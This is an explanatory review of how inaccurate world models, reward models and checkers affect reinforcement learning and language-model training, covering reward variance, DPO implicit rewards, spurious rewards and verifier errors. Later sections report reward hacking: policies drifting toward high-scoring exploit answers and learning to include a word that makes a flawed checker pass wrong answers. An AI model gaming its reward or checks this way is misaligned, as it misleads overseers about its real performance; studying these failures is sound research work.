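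Suppose a machine has to throw a ball to a target 10 meters away. A power setting of u sends the ball 3 + 0.5u meters, but the model predicts u meters. The machine therefore uses a setting of 10, and the ball lands at 8 meters. Subtracting 2 from the model's predictions makes them match this throw, so the machine next uses 12, which sends the ball 9 meters. Subtracting 1 more leads to a setting of 13, which sends it 9.5 meters. Each new throw halves the miss, even though the model's slope is still twice the true one and each correction makes its predictions right only for the last setting tried.

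Abbeel and colleagues obtained near-optimal performance on the real system with a crude model and a few real trials. *Learning and control with inaccurate models*, a Stanford thesis, presents a policy gradient method that relies even less on the model, since it needs only the signs of certain derivatives. Both approaches assume that trying a policy on the real system is practical and that a failed trial does no serious harm.

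### When the planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner can also do badly with a model that is almost always right. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, each with a true value between 0 and 10. The model predicts the value of 999 plans perfectly but predicts 20 for the remaining one, which is worth 0. A planner that checks all the plans will choose the worthless one.

More search makes this problem worse. A planner that checks 10 plans at random has a 1% chance of finding the worthless plan, and one that checks 500 has a 50% chance. Hamrick and colleagues found a broadly similar decline when they let trained agents search much longer than usual. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the standard search. They suggest that compounding model errors may be the reason.

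*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that a system may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong or, conversely, act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Real experience can correct a model, as it can a critic. In offline learning, however, the model usually stays fixed after its initial training, so developers need another safeguard, such as penalizing plans the model is uncertain about.

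Eysenbach and colleagues trained the model and policy together on a single objective. In addition to the task reward, each imagined transition earns

$$\log \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{q(s' \mid s, a)}$$

where p is the transition's probability in the real environment and q is its probability in the model. If the model makes a transition twice as likely as it really is, the policy loses log 2, or about 0.69. Since p is unknown, a classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones estimates the ratio. The researchers proved that the resulting objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, whatever the model and policy, although in practice this depends on the accuracy of the classifier.

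When outcomes are partly random, the best model for this objective is inaccurate. It weights the true probability of each possible course of events by its return. If two outcomes with returns of 1 and 3 are equally likely, the model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. It therefore predicts an average return of 2.5, when the true average is 2, but the penalty prevents this optimism from inflating the objective. In simple tasks, the optimistic model helped the system explore.

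### When the goal or the environment changes

A model that works well for one task may fail when the task changes. Lambert and colleagues took models from ordinary CartPole training, where the cart should stay near the center, and used them to plan how to hold the cart at other positions. The planner did well near the center and worse farther away. Training had produced little data from the farther positions because a successful controller keeps the cart near the center.

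An accurate model doesn't fully solve this problem if the planner's other components are tied to the old task. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a game like Pac-Man and tested them on a different kind of maze. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance fell sharply with more. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores stayed well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

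An agent can also miss changes to its environment. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) tested Dreamer, which trains its policy on experience imagined by its world model. In one maze, stepping on lava at first ended the run with a penalty. The lava later became safe, opening a shortcut to the goal, but Dreamer never found the shortcut. PPO, which has no world model, found it, and a system with a rule-based world model found it faster than PPO.

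Dreamer adapted well, and faster than PPO, both to the opposite change, in which safe lava became harmful, and to a change in the key that opened a door. This is probably because these changes made the old policy fail, which produced the data needed to correct the model. When the lava became safe, the old route still worked, so the system could keep reaching the goal without testing its outdated prediction about the lava.

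## Reward models that rank poorly and still train good language models

A language model trained to maximize a reward model's scores can improve a great deal even if the reward model puts a third of the language model's answers in the wrong order. It can also improve very slowly when the reward model makes no ranking mistakes.

### The usual test

Developers usually test a reward model by its ranking accuracy on prompts that come with a better and a worse answer. Guessing gives 50%.

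As Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, this test became standard mainly because it requires only preference labels, not the true reward. It also takes much less compute than training a language model on every candidate reward model. And if a reward model agrees with people about which answer is better, training a language model to score higher on it should improve the answers.

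But accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores in a pair are, and it depends on where the pairs come from. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, while benchmark pairs usually come from other models.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model also has to spread out the scores of the answers a policy is likely to write. They measure this spread by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the policy π writes to the same prompt:

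$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If the variance is small, the advantages are small too, and the policy gradient almost vanishes. The researchers proved that the gradient can't recover quickly either, because its own rate of change is also small. Let V be the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time t that the policy needs to gain a given amount of reward is then at least

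$$t \;\ge\; c\,V^{-1/3}$$

The constant c depends on the size of the gain, the penalty for leaving the starting model, the maximum answer length and the network. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for any language model that writes one token at a time, and it limits how fast both the true reward and the reward model's score can grow.

The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. Razin and colleagues proved that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. This theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each possible answer. Both this theorem and the bound assume exact gradients.

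An example with three answers shows how this can happen.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Terrible | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong. With exact gradients, each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The good answer's advantage is 1 − 0.99001, or about 0.01, under model A and 1 − 0.1005, or about 0.9, under model B, so model B raises that answer's logit about 90 times as fast. Model B also lowers the ordinary answer's logit, which model A barely changes. At the start, the true reward rises about 176 times as fast under model B as under model A.

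A reward model can score the best of n possible answers far above the rest and rank all the others backwards. It orders correctly only the pairs that include the best answer, which make up 2/n of all pairs. With 1,000 answers, its pairwise accuracy is 0.2%, yet it still trains the policy toward the best answer.

Multiplying model A's scores by a large number does not solve the problem in practice, because training estimates the gradient from samples and the multiplication amplifies the noise as much as the signal. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the trends.

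### Testing the theory

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share of training prompts whose pairs came from the policy from 0% to 100%. They built a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt.

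| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on existing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
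| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner than those from the true reward and sometimes reversed.

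After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, and the sample includes only a handful of rewards. Accuracy still mattered, because an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

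The researchers also proved that the best reward model can differ from one starting policy to another, because a reward model may separate the likely answers of one policy but not those of another. They tested this by training several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the best reward model did vary with the policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and its own scores rose the most, but without a corresponding rise in the true reward.

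### Benchmark scores and training results

How much accuracy matters also depends on how the reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared this use with PPO training. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on other tasks was 0.87.

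Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, about level with a comparable model that averaged 60.3 on the tasks. Weaker reward models produced worse policies, so the benchmark could be used to rule out bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. For each reward model, they used the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have hidden some differences.

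Some high-scoring reward models did not help at all. Language models trained with PPO did much worse when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, even though both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base. They also did worse when the reward model had trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

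Researchers had already reported in 2024 that a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the language model trained with it. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer questions and got the best results from moderately accurate reward models. But they graded the answers with other reward models, whose accuracies of 70% to 78% were barely higher than those of the best ones under test, so grading mistakes could account for some of the paradox. Ivison and colleagues, whom Malik and colleagues cite, found that reward models with different accuracies gave similar PPO results. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of markedly different quality.

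*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the same mismatch in language models trained to write stories. At each step the model wrote two stories, a judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the immediate ones trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 961 under the immediate judge and 803 under the reasoning judge.

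The two kinds of judge differed in how they learned as well as in whether they reasoned, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. The ratings came from a larger learned judge that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs. Like the judges it favored, it answered immediately, so it may miss the same flaws. A limited check with another learned judge was inconclusive. Among judges that answered immediately, larger ones trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

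Better-chosen test pairs may make accuracy a better predictor of downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Why some ranking errors don't matter

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They explain this by looking at which answers gain probability during training.

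An answer that scores below the policy's current average normally loses probability, and a somewhat higher or lower score makes little difference. If the average is 0 and a reward model scores two bad answers at −0.9 and −0.7 in the wrong order, the error is usually harmless. Errors on answers the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first, because each answer's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its probability.

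Other errors speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 20% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over many bad answers. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. Each answer's logit is pushed by the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains probability so fast that the best one initially loses some. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer gets a positive push.

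Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof uses a simplified policy and exact gradients, but a similar effect appeared when they trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for following just one sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one. The model could learn both when it was rewarded only for following them together.

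They also proposed a modified accuracy measure that doesn't count a ranking error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still weak.

### The reward implied by a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π_ref. For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes this objective is

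$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, and that divergence is zero only when π = π\*. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

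The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. The remaining term is the implicit reward. DPO uses it in place of a learned reward in the usual preference model and adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons.

The implicit reward measures how much training raised an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. Suppose training raises the probability of a better answer from 1% to 2% and lowers that of a worse one from 10% to 5%. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.07 and −0.07, which rank the answers correctly, but the model still writes the worse answer more often.

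In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured this second kind of ranking, which uses the policy's own probabilities. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested gave the preferred answer the higher probability in less than 60% of pairs. Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 42% of pairs on one dataset, or 54% after an adjustment for answer length. Length matters because longer answers usually have lower probabilities and people often prefer them. If training had fully optimized its objective on perfect data, the model would typically have reached 98% or 99%. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the implicit reward.

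The DPO loss explains how the two rankings can come apart. Let c be the logarithm of how many times more probable the worse answer is under the starting model. Before training, the loss on the pair is log 2, or 0.69, and any value below that means the implicit reward is right. But the policy's probabilities are in the right order only once the loss is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.13 for c = 20 and 0.007 for c = 50. Gaps as large as these values of c can easily arise between long answers, because small differences multiply over hundreds of tokens. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, and the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when its validation loss was lowest.

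A model that ranks the dataset's answer pairs poorly can still write better answers than before, since the answers it writes need not be in those pairs. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

The implicit reward also tends to rank answers less accurately than an explicit reward model, a separate model that computes a score from its internal representation of the whole answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same data. The table gives both kinds' average accuracies after training on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences.

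| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of alternatives, including synonyms, so training on one phrasing can lower the reward of another with the same meaning. In an experiment where the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Yet after training on chat, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, so they learn more than wording.

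A good implicit reward doesn't guarantee a capable policy either. Razin and colleagues trained a language model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never generated a correct route. It could rank the pairs correctly by making correct routes somewhat more likely relative to incorrect ones, even if their total probability stayed close to zero.

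### Over-optimization and regret

A policy can do well for a while under a reward model with a serious error, then get worse as it moves away from its starting point. In this process, called over-optimization, the reward model's scores keep rising while the true reward falls. In the story-writing experiment, the policy trained with the reasoning judge fell from a peak rating of 803 to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an untrained version of the judge was rated 542, although the untrained judge's accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 83.2% for the trained one.

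We can calculate the effect in a small case with the formula for π\*. Suppose a policy initially writes ordinary answers 89.9% of the time, good ones 10% and an exploit 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the exploit a 2. The table shows the best policy for this reward model as the penalty β weakens.

| Penalty β | Share of exploits | Average score | Average true reward |
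|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

With a penalty of 0.3, the policy becomes more than four times as good as it was before training, even though the reward model gives the worst answer the highest score. Anyone who evaluated only this policy would see a success. The policy becomes worse than it was before training if the penalty is 0.2.

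The error would be hard to find in data from the starting policy. The reward model correctly ranks 98.9% of pairs of different kinds of answer drawn from that policy, and its mean squared error over single answers is 0.009. Yet with a penalty of 0.1, regret, which is the gap between the best possible true reward and the true reward the policy earns, is 1.99 out of a maximum of 2. Low error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, because the error is an average over the answers in the data and training changes which answers the policy writes.

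A lower error helps if the penalty stays fixed. If the exploit's starting probability were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the policy trained with a penalty of 0.2 would earn a true reward of 0.92. But halving the penalty to 0.1 would lower that to −0.38. How small the error has to be depends on how far training can move the policy.

The experiments with Pythia-2.8B show that it matters which answers developers use to measure a reward model's error. Of the five reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's answers was the most accurate on existing answers (76.2%) but the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). Reward models with this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

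## Good policies from rewards that are wrong on purpose

A policy can do well even if its reward carries no information about the task. Researchers have shown this by replacing the true reward with zeros, random numbers or its opposite, and training as usual. Any success must then come from something else, such as the training data or abilities that a language model already had.

### Offline learning with the wrong reward

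Li and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning using recordings of hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. An offline algorithm called ATAC then learned a policy from each altered dataset.

These policies often did much better than the policy that had produced the recordings. They also often beat behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, and in a few cases they beat the policy trained on the true reward. The robot also stayed upright longer, although none of the three rewards was designed to encourage this.

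The algorithm and the data together explain this. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they give low values to actions that could lead outside the recordings. If the reward is useless, the policy mainly maximizes its time in familiar situations. In the hopper data, a recording stops when the robot falls, so the policy can stay in familiar situations only by keeping the robot upright.

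Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that contains a key, worth 1, and lava, worth −1. Each recording ends when the agent touches the lava or reaches a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Suppose γ is 0.99, a pessimistic algorithm assigns a value of −100 where the recorded data runs out, and the reward has the wrong sign, so that lava is worth 1 and the key is worth −1.

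| Path | Reward with the wrong sign | Cost of running out of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava at step 5 | +0.96 | −95.1 | −94.1 |
| Wanders until the limit at step 50 | 0 | −60.5 | −60.5 |
| Reaches the key at step 10 and stays | −0.91 | 0 | −0.91 |

The policy takes the path to the key even though the reward penalizes it. In the experiment, all three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy, while behavior cloning failed.

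The researchers also proved a general version, in which the learned policy is nearly optimal for the true reward and rarely leaves the data if three conditions hold. The data must cover everything the best policy does, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and there must be a positive data bias, which means that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward is also nearly optimal for the true one. Recordings of an optimal policy are an extreme case of this bias, because a policy can stay within them only by acting optimally, whatever the reward.

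The main experiments trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 datasets of simulated walking and running and 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Wrong rewards produced good policies in some of these settings but not others. On half-cheetah, a running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so a recording's length doesn't indicate its quality, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning. Wrong rewards also did worse than the true reward on hopper data from many different policies, which offers many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor. Collecting more varied data can therefore hurt if the reward is unreliable. The choice of algorithm also mattered, and CQL failed almost completely on a two-legged walking robot.

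Li and colleagues warn that the data may be biased against what the user wants. For example, if every recorded driver speeds, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will speed too, even if it is rewarded for keeping to the limit.

### Random rewards for language models

Language models usually generate new answers during training, so a fixed dataset can't constrain them in the same way. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains from meaningless rewards here too. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the table shows its gains.

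| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance (any answer, half the time) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Among the other models, OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little from meaningless rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all these models' training cutoffs, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

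Training with random rewards sometimes improves a policy, and researchers disagree about why. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so every answer has an average advantage of zero, which makes the average policy gradient zero even though the policy sometimes improves. The policy still changes during training because individual updates aren't zero.

### Habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model had learned a useful habit in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. It wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without further training. The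 same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening this habit helps only a model that is good at reasoning with code.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, according to the 2026 revision of the paper by Shao and colleagues. Once a token's probability has moved past the clipping limits, clipping removes pushes that would take it further, but not pushes in the opposite direction. With random rewards, the remaining pushes therefore tend to bring the probability back toward its old value.

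Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why clipping favors tokens that are already likely. With the usual limits of 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.85 can't pass the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although results varied widely between runs and some still improved.

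Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their experiments with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and runs without it often improved while runs with it could get worse. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the training runs because it compares absolute sizes, and a small, consistent bias adds up over many updates while random changes partly cancel. Clipping did make the model's outputs more predictable, but not reliably more accurate.

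### Leaked test questions

A model may also have seen the test questions during pretraining. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Random rewards might therefore help Qwen recall memorized answers.

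To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and trained the same Qwen model on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Part of the gain on MATH-500 may only reflect a starting score that was measured too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Without that format, the untrained model did about as well as the model trained with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to most of the seven popular papers they examined, including *Spurious Rewards*. The starting scores in those papers were well below official or standardized results, and some trained models scored lower than the original model did when tested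 properly.

Leaked test questions don't easily explain every result. Chen and colleagues saw gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning, while a smaller Qwen math model that may also have seen the test did not improve in the same way. However, they note that the models behind the Llama version also show signs of having seen MATH-500, which weakens this evidence.

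Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage to them. For a group of G answers, n of them correct, they measure how much of the advantage that correct answers should receive is lost. The average loss is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The smaller loss could explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain improvement. The loss is also 1.75 if only two answers are correct, and random rewards on average give correct answers no advantage in any of these cases.

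### The same rewards for different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the model more directly, using synthetic arithmetic word problems and two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused data. Each version wrote a set of answers, which received random rewards. The researchers then trained both versions on both sets, running each combination 16 times.

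| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining version | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining version | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training version | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, the two versions learned from the same answers with the same rewards, so the number of wrongly rewarded answers can't explain the difference between them. The mid-training version must have had abilities that a random change could bring out. The problems were synthetic, so memorized test answers are an unlikely explanation.

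Random rewards can raise accuracy even when the training questions are meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised a later mid-training version's accuracy on real test problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They acknowledge that the model may have learned something fairly superficial, such as more reliably producing the kind of answer it could already give.

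The gains were also unreliable. When the early mid-training version generated its own answers during training, only four of eight runs ended with large gains. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Such unreliable gains are easier to reconcile with the failure of random rewards on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

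In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in automatic checks and consider the cause of these gains unresolved. The experiments differ in models, prompts and training settings, and several proposed causes could operate together.

### How much error a checker can make

Ordinary training uses a checker that is usually but not always right. It can pass a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model used as a checker had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%.

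Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how such errors affect GRPO. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that pass and FN the share of correct answers that fail. A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. The difference is known as Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - FP - FN$$

If J is positive, correct answers get higher rewards on average and become more likely. If J is zero, the average update is zero. If J is negative, which happens when the two error rates add up to more than 100%, wrong answers get higher rewards on average and training makes the model worse.

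In a simplified model, Rad and colleagues also derived the speed of learning. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer to a given problem, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The table applies this formula to a problem that the policy gets wrong half the time.

| False positives | False negatives | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J | Speed relative to a perfect checker |
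|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 80% | 30% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 85% | 5% | 95% | 85% | 0.1 | 17% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | −0.1 | −10% |

A checker that accepts 85% of wrong answers can still improve the policy if it accepts a larger share of correct ones, which makes J positive. In this model, training with any such checker eventually leads to perfect accuracy on every problem the policy sometimes solves, and the checker's errors affect only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs and deliberately added errors to the checks. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

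The kind of error also mattered. With J at 0.3, final accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. One reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which false positives increase when most answers are wrong, as they may be early in training. If 90% of answers are wrong, then by the formula, learning is about twice as fast with 40% false negatives and no false positives as with 40% false positives and no false negatives, although J is 0.6 in both cases.

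Results from other experiments are mixed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which made J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30%, which left J at 0.4. The Qwen result may overstate how much error training can tolerate, because Wu and colleagues found that this model could reproduce the rest of 21.2% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of their text.

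In practice, random errors can lower the final result as well as delay it, because training usually stops after a fixed number of steps and a penalty for moving away from the starting model can hold the policy at a level that depends on J. Another study that Gupta and Joshi review used both a fixed number of steps and this penalty, without clipping, and random errors lowered its results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

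The random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* have a J of zero, because correct and wrong answers are equally likely to earn them. The formula predicts no systematic change, but the Qwen model gained 21.4 points. Rewarding only wrong answers gives a negative J, and the model still gained 24.1 points. So J measures the effect of the information in the reward but not the other effects of training.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

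The formula also assumes that the error rates don't depend on what the policy writes. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain word. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first, J is 0.99. But the policy can learn to include the word every time. Every wrong answer then passes, and J is zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic errors can delay learning, stop it early or make performance collapse, and that neither J nor the overall error rate reliably predicts which will happen. In an experiment of this kind on arithmetic problems, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker and 0.6% with one that also accepted answers containing the word "python". When the word triggered a false positive only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

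Systematic errors are less harmful if the policy can't learn to cause them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real sets of unit tests that let some wrong programs through, and found that such programs did not become more common during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, such leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. Judging the policy by its training reward alone would therefore have overestimated its performance.

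### Wrong rewards as a control

These experiments suggest a way to test any claim that a policy learned from its reward. Developers can repeat the training with a reward that carries no information about the task, changing nothing else. If the policy does equally well, the information in the true reward wasn't necessary for the result.
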